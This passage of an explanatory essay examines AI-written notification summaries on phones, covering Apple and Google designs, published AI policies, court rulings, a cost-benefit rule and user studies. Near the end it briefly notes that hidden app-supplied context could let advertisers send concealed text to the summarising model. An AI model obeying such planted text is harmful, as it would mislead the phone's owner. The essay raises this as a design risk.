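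A literal summary also has a drawback, because it puts the abuse on a screen that other people can see. Under Apple's 2024 grading scheme, graders marked a summary down both for unsafe content and for missing essential points, so they could have failed a faithful summary of this text as unsafe and the polite one as incomplete.

A summary such as "Hostile message: says he will be outside your office at six" would spare the reader the insult and keep the threat. OpenAI applies a similar principle when local law forces a model to leave something out. It wants the reply to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without repeating it. A reader could reasonably ask a phone to hide insults on those terms. Without such a request, the phone's maker should not decide for the reader that a former partner's messages need softening.

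A false accusation creates a different conflict. If a colleague named Priya writes "Tom took the money from the till" and Tom didn't, Tom would like the phone to drop the sentence. But Priya and the reader would both have reason to object, since the accusation is the point of the message. The best the phone can do for Tom is to attribute the accusation to Priya, as in "Priya says Tom took the money", and add nothing to it.

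### What the companies have published

Apple came close to accepting the argument in 2024, when it wrote in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* that a feature might need tighter limits if its output could go "beyond a user's specified intent". Apple wrote that features that work as tools can be more permissive because they carry out what the user wants. An unsolicited rewrite seems to belong to the first kind, since the user has specified nothing about the message.

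However, Apple was discussing harmful content. The sentence follows a description of its safety taxonomy, whose 12 categories and 51 subcategories include hate speech and illegal activities. Apple didn't extend the idea to accuracy or say whether summaries of other people's messages go beyond the user's intent. Its four principles for responsible AI cover empowering users, representing them authentically, designing with care and protecting privacy, but don't mention the people who write to those users.

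Apple also reported running separate guardrail models that check the input and output of its features for potential harm. This matters for the fifth premise because a maker that can check each output for hate speech before showing it could, in principle, also check whether the message entails the summary, and show the original if it doesn't. The extra check would take time and battery power, which may be a fair reason to summarise fewer messages.

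Under OpenAI's more specific rule, a model that translates, annotates or reformats a text "should not change any aspects of the text" that nobody asked it to change. This wording is from the October 2025 Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those updates don't mention this rule.

The rule covers how a model should transform a text after somebody has asked. On a phone, the maker's software sends the model Nina's messages with an instruction to summarise them, so every rewrite that is unsolicited for her reaches the model as a request. OpenAI's distinction between people and software makes this worse. In a conversation, the model may point out that something in the text looks wrong, but when a program will use the output directly, OpenAI generally wants the transformed text without comment. A lock-screen summary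 belongs to the second category, so the model is least likely to add a caveat for the reader who is least prepared for a mistake.

Two other parts of the Model Spec do favour restraint. OpenAI ranks no answer above a wrong answer, even if the wrong answer is hedged. On a lock screen, the reader loses unusually little when the model gives no answer, because the screen can show the sender's own words instead. OpenAI also asks models that take actions to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users, and a sender is often a non-user. But it wrote that passage with actions such as sending emails and deleting files in mind.

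The Model Spec does not cover whether a phone should rewrite messages at all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". That limit is reasonable for a document about models, but it leaves the main decision in an unsolicited rewrite, whether to make one, to product designers. OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for them there.

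Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be honest and considerate toward everyone, including people whose instructions it doesn't act on. The constitution also treats selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception. If Nina texts her brother and a model deliberately leaves out her last message to mislead him, it clearly breaks that rule. But most bad rewrites are mistakes, and a rule against trying to deceive doesn't settle how careful a model must be when the reader never asked for the rewrite.

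### Decided cases

The ruling closest to unsolicited rewrites comes from Munich. Two publishers there complained that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, linked them to scams and subscription traps. According to the lawyer Patrick Zeller, the Regional Court found that these claims appeared in none of the summary's sources. The judges distinguished the summary from ordinary search results and held Google directly liable for it as Google's own content. Zeller dates the preliminary ruling to 28 May 2026, while Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, gives the date as 12 June.

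The court granted a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. The security industry association ASIS reports that the court considered Google's notice telling users to verify the information insufficient, and reasoned that only Google could correct the system that had produced the answer. Both points apply rather well to summaries on a lock screen, which neither the sender nor the person named can change. The analogy isn't complete, because an AI Overview appears as Google's answer, while a notification summary appears under somebody else's name.

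A court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in 2025, on different facts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. He had asked for the summary, knew what he was using, and could check it. Someone who glances at a notification may not have asked for a summary, may not know that an AI wrote it, and may have no way to check it. The case is a trial court's decision about one conversation, so it binds nobody else, but it fits the idea that a request changes what the maker owes.

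On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims against Google by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, over the unpaid use of their content in AI Overviews. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Mehta as writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that he noted the claims rested on an "expectation" about how Google would behave, without a formal agreement.

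CJR reports that in March another judge had dismissed a suit by two small news publishers, who alleged that Google had become "America's largest news publisher". These cases concerned competition and money, so they don't settle whether a platform must rewrite headlines accurately. But they make it harder to argue that American antitrust law already obliges Google to treat publishers fairly.

### Pending cases

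Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, so the German position could change. In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI. On 24 July 2026, Google lost its bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The suit can continue, but no court has found that Google defamed him.

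### Untested theories

Nadal could in theory have sued over the alert that used his name. Defamation law generally requires a false statement to reach only one person other than its subject, so a summary on a single phone could be enough. The damages might be tiny, and he would first have to find out about the alert. It is also unclear whom he should sue, because the line appeared under the BBC's name but Apple's model wrote it. American law protects online services from liability for what other people publish through them. A maker might claim that protection for a summary of somebody else's news, though the obvious reply is that the false words were the maker's own.

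False attribution seems to fit the sender's complaint better. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people object when someone issues to the public a literary work falsely attributed to them. The politician Alan Clark won such a case in 1998 against the Evening Standard, which had printed spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The introduction named the real writer, but the judge found that this didn't undo the impression the heading made. A publisher could similarly argue that a small icon doesn't undo the impression made by a false alert. But the publisher would still have to show that a line of a few words counts as a literary work, and that a summary written separately on each phone has been issued to the public.

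Authors in many countries also have a right of integrity. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets them object to distortions of their work that would harm their honour or reputation. The British version excludes works made for reporting current events, which rules out most news alerts. In the United States, the statutory right covers only visual art. But in 1976 an American appeals court sided with the comedy group Monty Python under other laws, after the broadcaster ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme. The court doubted that a disclaimer would have solved the problem, since viewers couldn't compare the cut version with the whole. A 2003 Supreme Court decision weakened part of the legal basis for that ruling.

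The EU's AI Act might apply to the model rather than to each rewritten line. AI Forensics argues that Apple's on-device model is large enough to count as general-purpose AI under the Act, and that its reach could even make it a model with systemic risk, according to The Decoder. Apple hasn't signed the voluntary code of practice for such models and benefits from a two-year transition period. Duties under the Act would be owed mainly to regulators.

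They would do little to help Nina. The false line about her reached one person and probably didn't damage her reputation in any way a court would recognise, and a four-message chat about an eye appointment is unlikely to lead to a copyright suit. Private senders write most of the messages that phones summarise, and for now a stricter duty for them would have to come from the maker's own rules.

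## When an assistant should summarise, quote or leave a message alone

A maker that writes its own rules has to decide what the phone should show for each incoming message. It has five options, and Nina's four messages about her father's eye appointment show how they differ.

| What the phone does | What her brother sees | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the original | All four messages | They fill the screen, he skims them, and people nearby can read them |
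| Cuts it short | "Dad's eye appointment is at 3 tomorrow. The clinic..." | The part that matters comes after the cut |
| Copies one sentence | "I'm not free to drive him" | The model picks the wrong sentence, or one that makes no sense alone |
| Writes a summary | "Dad's appointment is at 3, Nina can't drive" | Any part of it may be wrong, under Nina's name |
| Gives a name and a count | "Nina: 4 messages" | Nothing tells him that he needs to act |

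Only the summary can attribute words to Nina that she didn't write. It also gives her brother the most information in the least space, so he would lose something if summaries were banned.

### A rule for choosing

The comparison of seconds saved with expected harm is more useful if it includes the chance that the reader checks. A rewrite is then worth showing only if:

B > p × (1 − c) × H

B is the benefit of the rewrite over the next best option, and p is the chance of a material change. c is the chance that the reader sees the original before acting, and H is the average harm if the reader doesn't. B and H are again measured in the reader's time.

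Here are three invented examples. In the first, friends have written 500 words about a weekend away, which the phone could reduce to 20. The second is a message from a courier: "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow between 2 and 4 pm. Somebody must be at home to sign for it." The third is from a sister: "Grandad died last night. Mum is at the hospital and will ring you at six. Please don't tell the boys yet." The phone could shorten the sister's message to "Grandad died last night; Mum will ring at six".

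The time saved assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute. All the other numbers are made up.

| | Group chat | Delivery notice | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, time saved | 120 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| p | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| c | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| H | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| p × (1 − c) × H | 36 s | 14 s | 86 s |
| Highest p at which rewriting pays | 1 in 6 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 2,880 |
| Decision | Summarise | Leave alone | Leave alone |

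The group chat passes even though its summary is five times as likely to be wrong as the others, while the delivery notice fails because summarising it would save so little.

The figure for the death favours the rewrite too much. A reader who learns of a death from a curt line that the phone wrote can't undo that by opening the message, so for that kind of harm c is zero, and p would have to be below 1 in 28,800. A day of the reader's time is also a strange measure of the harm, but any higher figure would strengthen the case for leaving the message alone.

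It is easy to misuse c. A maker should estimate it for wrong lines, not for all lines, because a falsely reassuring summary gives people less reason to open the message. Nor does a high c do much to justify a rewrite, since a reader who opens the message anyway saves no time. If readers open right and wrong lines equally often, the benefit is (1 − c) × s, where s is the time saved by someone who reads only the summary. The factor (1 − c) then cancels and leaves:

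s > p × H

The group chat still passes, by 120 seconds to 90. But "people will check" is no defence on this version of the test, because checking the original removes the benefit as well as the harm. The main exception is a summary that helps someone decide whether to open a chat now or this evening, which is useful even if they later read every word.

### How small chances add up

Suppose a better model makes a material change in only 1 rewrite in 10,000, and six readers in ten see the original in time. For a phone that rewrites ten messages a day, the chance that its owner acts on at least one wrong line within a year is:

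1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.00004)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

Across ten million such phones, the model would materially change 10,000 messages a day, and readers would act on 4,000 of them.

These totals change what a maker can foresee, but not the decision about any single message, because the seconds saved add up too. If one message in 1,000 is as serious as the sister's, about four people a day would act on a wrong version of one, and the maker couldn't call any of these cases a freak accident. If the assistant left every message that serious alone, each reader would lose about 11 seconds a year.

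### Abstaining when unsure

A maker can estimate an average p by testing thousands of summaries, but the phone has to decide about one message. And p depends partly on things outside the text. For example, whether it matters that a summary leaves out "I'm not free to drive him" depends on what Nina's brother had assumed.

Missing context causes much of the problem. A model given one short sentence from a conversation may well misread it, whereas a reasonably long document gives it enough context (Android Authority, 2025). 9to5Mac traced many of Apple's errors to the same cause.

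A phone can't measure p directly, but it can look for warning signs. Some are in the source, such as a "she" with no earlier name, a "not" or an "unless", or several people talking at once. Others appear only after the model has written a summary, when the phone can check whether the message entails it, or have the model summarise the message twice and compare the results. Neither check is reliable. For example, a model that mistakes "new balance" for the shoe company may do so both times.

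Even a mediocre check can be worthwhile. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 group chats like the one in the table would get a materially wrong summary, and that a check catches 35 of these but also rejects 95 of the 950 good summaries. The phone shows the original chat in those 130 cases, which takes up at most 4 hours and 20 minutes of readers' time in total. The check prevents about 7 hours of harm and reduces the share of wrong summaries among those shown from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

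Google says a Pixel might not summarise a message that is too short, consists only of emoji, or mixes languages so that the phone can't tell which one it is in. These conditions all concern the original message, and Google describes no check of the finished summary.

### What people asked for

The formula treats B as time, but readers want different things from a summary, and some of their wishes conflict with fidelity.

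*From Overwhelmed to Overview* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month study of NotiSummary, an Android app the researchers released on Google's app store. The app sent a phone's notifications to GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, with an instruction to summarise them in a brief statement. Users could rewrite the instruction. Of the 79 adults who received at least one summary, 57 stopped using the app within three days, and the median user received two summaries.

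Some of those who left early probably had too little to summarise, since 36 per cent of the summaries they requested by hand covered five notifications or fewer. The 22 who stayed asked for a summary on about four in ten visits to the app.

The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had used NotiSummary for at least a week. The interviewees wanted more or less detail depending on what they expected a message to contain. They only needed to know that a routine invoice had arrived, but they wanted the topic of an unfamiliar email so that they could decide whether to open it. They wanted the conclusion of anything long and probably important. One complained that the summary of a weather alert mentioned the temperature but left out the number. Another said that the summary "Typhoon Precaution Notice" didn't help, because he would still have to read the school's whole email.

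A woman's friend had written at length about a doll with no mouth, using many symbols and emoji. The woman saw emotion in chats as filler and wanted the summary to mention only the doll and the missing mouth. Another user had told the app to report the sentiment of messages, so no single style of summary could suit both.

A year later, Hsu, Chen and colleagues at the same university studied what people would want from a future system (*I Want It to Do More Than Deliver*, 2026). They interviewed 13 people and ran five design workshops of nearly five hours each, in which 22 people sketched their ideas. Many participants wanted the phone to interpret messages and tell them what to do next. One wanted to ask what her boss needed from her that day and hear, "Nothing, you're done for the day."

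That answer is much riskier than a summary. It is true only if the phone has found and understood every message from the boss, and an employee has no reason to check an answer they believe. Another participant wanted the phone to look up background on a worrying health message so she could confirm that all was normal. If the phone got this wrong, she might not call a doctor.

Other wishes are compatible with fidelity. Several participants wanted details in layers, with the sender or the gist first and the rest when they chose to look. One sketched a "frosted glass" screen that would show that a work message had arrived but hide its contents until she was ready. Such a screen could show only the sender's name and the number of messages, so a model wouldn't need to write anything.

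Neither study measured how common these wishes are. The participants were mostly young people in Taiwan, and everyone who used NotiSummary had chosen to install it or agreed to try it. Hsu and colleagues did not test a working system, so their participants did not experience the mistakes a real one would make.

A phone could satisfy many of the riskier wishes by keeping its own advice separate from the sender's words. It could quote Nina, "I'm not free to drive him", and add "Your father may need a lift" underneath as its own suggestion, so that any mistake in the suggestion isn't attributed to her.

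### Rules for the wording

When summarising a message, the model may drop a whole claim, but if it keeps one, it must also keep the names, numbers, negations and hedges that belong to it. "House almost flooded" can become "Message about the house", but never "House flooded". This rule is better than requiring a summary to keep every such detail, because a receipt may list twelve prices when only the total matters, and one of Chen's interviewees wanted a beauty promotion cut down to the shop's name and the discount. The model may still drop a claim that matters, so the rule prevents false summaries better than incomplete ones.

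The model should also leave an ambiguity open unless earlier messages in the same conversation resolve it. One interviewee pointed out that friends often leave out a person's name because they all know who they mean. If the previous message was about Sam's mother, "Unclear who is ill" would be a silly summary of "She's ill". If the earlier messages don't show who is meant, the model should keep the sender's "she" and not rely on general knowledge about nurses and surgeons to fill the gap.

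A summary should report a question without answering it. This works badly for "Are you kidding me?", because "Asks whether you are kidding" is a ridiculous way to report someone's anger. Short questions are better quoted. Longer ones can be summarised, though sometimes awkwardly. Sattelberg of 9to5Google received a message from a podcast guest asking whether she had to record her own audio or could use her Chromebook. His Pixel's summary conveyed the point, but it was jumbled and no longer sounded like her.

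One of Hsu's participants wanted "Yes" and "No" buttons under his mother's question about whether he was coming home for dinner. The buttons wouldn't break the rule as long as her question stayed visible above them, because he would give the answer himself.

A phone should merge messages only when it can detect that they are about the same thing, and otherwise give a count. People often want messages merged, but one student preferred "four stock market updates" to a single sentence covering several alerts with different details. He was right, because a count can't attribute one company's news to another. Merging is also fairly safe when the messages share a subject, such as five shops' discounts, and each item keeps its source. But even a single chat can contain unrelated messages. Sattelberg's Pixel, for example, blended a misdirected text into a round-up of holiday plans.

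### Rules for when to rewrite

Short messages should stay as they are, since under the rule they have almost nothing to gain from a rewrite. A short message can still be meaningless on its own. One interviewee saw a classmate's remark about "using inappropriate language" and couldn't tell what it referred to. In such cases, the assistant should show the preceding message and leave the remark unchanged. Some people may still want short messages made shorter or simpler, for instance on a watch or in a language they read slowly, and they can ask for that.

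Grave, legal, medical and financial messages should appear in the sender's words. There are three problems with this rule:

- A solicitor's email may be two pages long, with the deadline near the end. Showing its first two lines would be verbatim and useless, so the phone should quote the sentence with the deadline.
- A test result shown word for word on a lock screen may tell a whole meeting about somebody's illness. The clinic's name and a count would be better, and even the name may reveal too much.
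- The phone has to recognise a grave message. "He went peacefully at four" contains no word for death, and "Call me when you get this" could be about anything.

The last problem is the most serious because no list of words will solve it. It is another reason to leave short personal messages alone, since many of the worst messages are short.

The reader should be able to expand a summarised notification and see the original without opening the app, as a Pixel allows. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people sometimes avoid opening a message so that the sender won't know they have read it. The original should also be easy to find after the reader swipes the summary away. One of Chen's interviewees liked summaries because she could read one and then clear everything, and others wanted to recover notifications they had dismissed too quickly.

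A phone should correct a material error that the reader has already seen. If Nina's last message arrives after the summary and reverses it, her brother needs a new alert, ideally one that quotes her, because he may have stopped looking and would miss a silent replacement. For a trivial error, a correction would be a bigger nuisance than the mistake. Repeating a false claim in a correction can also spread it, so an alert about Rafael Nadal should say that an earlier summary was wrong about him and link to the story, without restating the claim.

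### What Google and Apple do

Google's design for the Pixel comes closer to these rules than Apple's. It summarises only conversations and long messages. Android Authority expected this to reduce mistakes by giving the model more context. Before the release, the site had found settings that limited summaries to messages of 25 to 200 words, delayed them until three minutes after a notification arrived, and capped them at 50 a day. Its article *Apple's most controversial AI feature is coming to Pixel phones* (2025) notes that Google may have changed these limits by the launch.

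If the limits were kept, the lower one seems low, since a 25-word text takes about six seconds to read and a ten-word summary saves less than four of them. The upper one seems odd, because the phone would leave messages of more than 200 words alone even though summarising them would save more than 45 seconds each. Perhaps the small model summarises long texts badly or too slowly.

Google's settings changed little in 2026. According to *New Android 17 Update Adds Notification Intelligence to Your Pixel* (Kellen, 2026), an August test version moved summaries into a new menu with other notification features but kept their separate switch.

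Apple lets owners turn summaries on or off by app and by broad category of app. But the app is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do, because Messages carries texts about both a pie and a death in the family, and Mail carries both newsletters and medical bills. Users may want finer control. One NotiSummary user told it to ignore messages about the game *Genshin Impact* on the chat service Discord, but not other Discord messages.

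### Whether a sender can refuse

The reader controls all of these switches. In March 2025 a marketing company posted a question on Apple's developer forum, titled *Apple Mail, Pre-header, Apple Intelligence*, asking whether a sender could make Mail show the sender's own preview text instead of an AI summary. According to Lane, senders have no such control over lock-screen summaries.

Apple's developer documentation supports this report. *UNNotificationContent* lists what a notification can contain, including its title, body, sound, urgency and the thread it belongs to. Apple doesn't describe any of these fields as a way to refuse or steer an AI summary. The few that mention a "summary" relate to older features that group notifications or deliver them at set times. The page covers only one part of Apple's system, so a control could exist elsewhere. When a developer mentioned AI summaries in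 a general forum question, *Recommendation for leveling up notification game*, the reply pointed to Apple's design guidance and named no such control.

The thread field, which apps use to group related alerts, may help a little. A publisher could give each story its own thread, making the phone less likely to combine three stories into one line. 9to5Mac suggested also letting apps supply background that the model could read but the user couldn't see. That might have prevented the false alert about Luigi Mangione, but any advertiser could also use it to send hidden text to the model that writes the summaries on the reader's lock screen.

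A simple "do not rewrite" mark would be safer. It need only stop the phone from changing the words. The phone could still cut the message short, move it down the list or reduce it to a name and a count, so marketers would gain no extra attention even if they put the mark on everything. They would have a motive to do so, as the company on Apple's forum said openly that it wanted to keep control of what customers saw. Nina would need a button in her messaging app and would rarely think to press it, so the mark would mostly help banks, clinics and newspapers. Private senders would still depend on the maker's restraint.

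### What caution costs

Joe Maring had Pixel notification summaries switched on for more than two months. In Android Authority's *After two months with the Pixel 10's newest AI feature*, he reports that every summary he saw was accurate. However, he probably saw no more than ten, despite receiving hundreds of notifications a day, and he often forgot that the feature existed. Some of the notifications that weren't summarised came from Gmail, a shop and a work-planning app, which Google doesn't include. Others came from long chats, which it does include.

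Ten good summaries are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that got one in four wrong would still produce ten good ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time. One of the summaries he praised was also incomplete. On Thanksgiving his mother sent 45 words about a coffee order, which the phone reduced to "Biggby order under Jennifer Gilbert; $40.26 plus $5 tip." That was enough to find the order, but it left out her love, the fact that she was sending him the money, and her request to make sure the shop gave him everything. Without that request, he might have come home without the cream.

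We can estimate the lost time with the invented numbers from earlier. Suppose a phone could rewrite ten messages a day, saving 2 seconds on each of nine short ones and 120 seconds on one long chat. Leaving the short ones alone would give up 18 of the 138 seconds. Withholding 13 per cent of the chat summaries, as the imperfect check did, would give up about 16 more. A phone that did both would keep roughly three-quarters of the time saved, and its owner would lose about three and a half hours a year.

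Withholding a summary does more harm to people who wouldn't otherwise read the original. One of Chen's interviewees said that after an afternoon away from her phone she sometimes deleted all her notifications unread, and then forgot to reply to people or missed something important. For her, B includes the messages she would have missed without a summary, and a phone that abstains too readily leaves her worse informed than one that makes an occasional mistake. But she was describing a large backlog, where the rule already favours a summary, so her case gives a maker little reason to rewrite a single short text.
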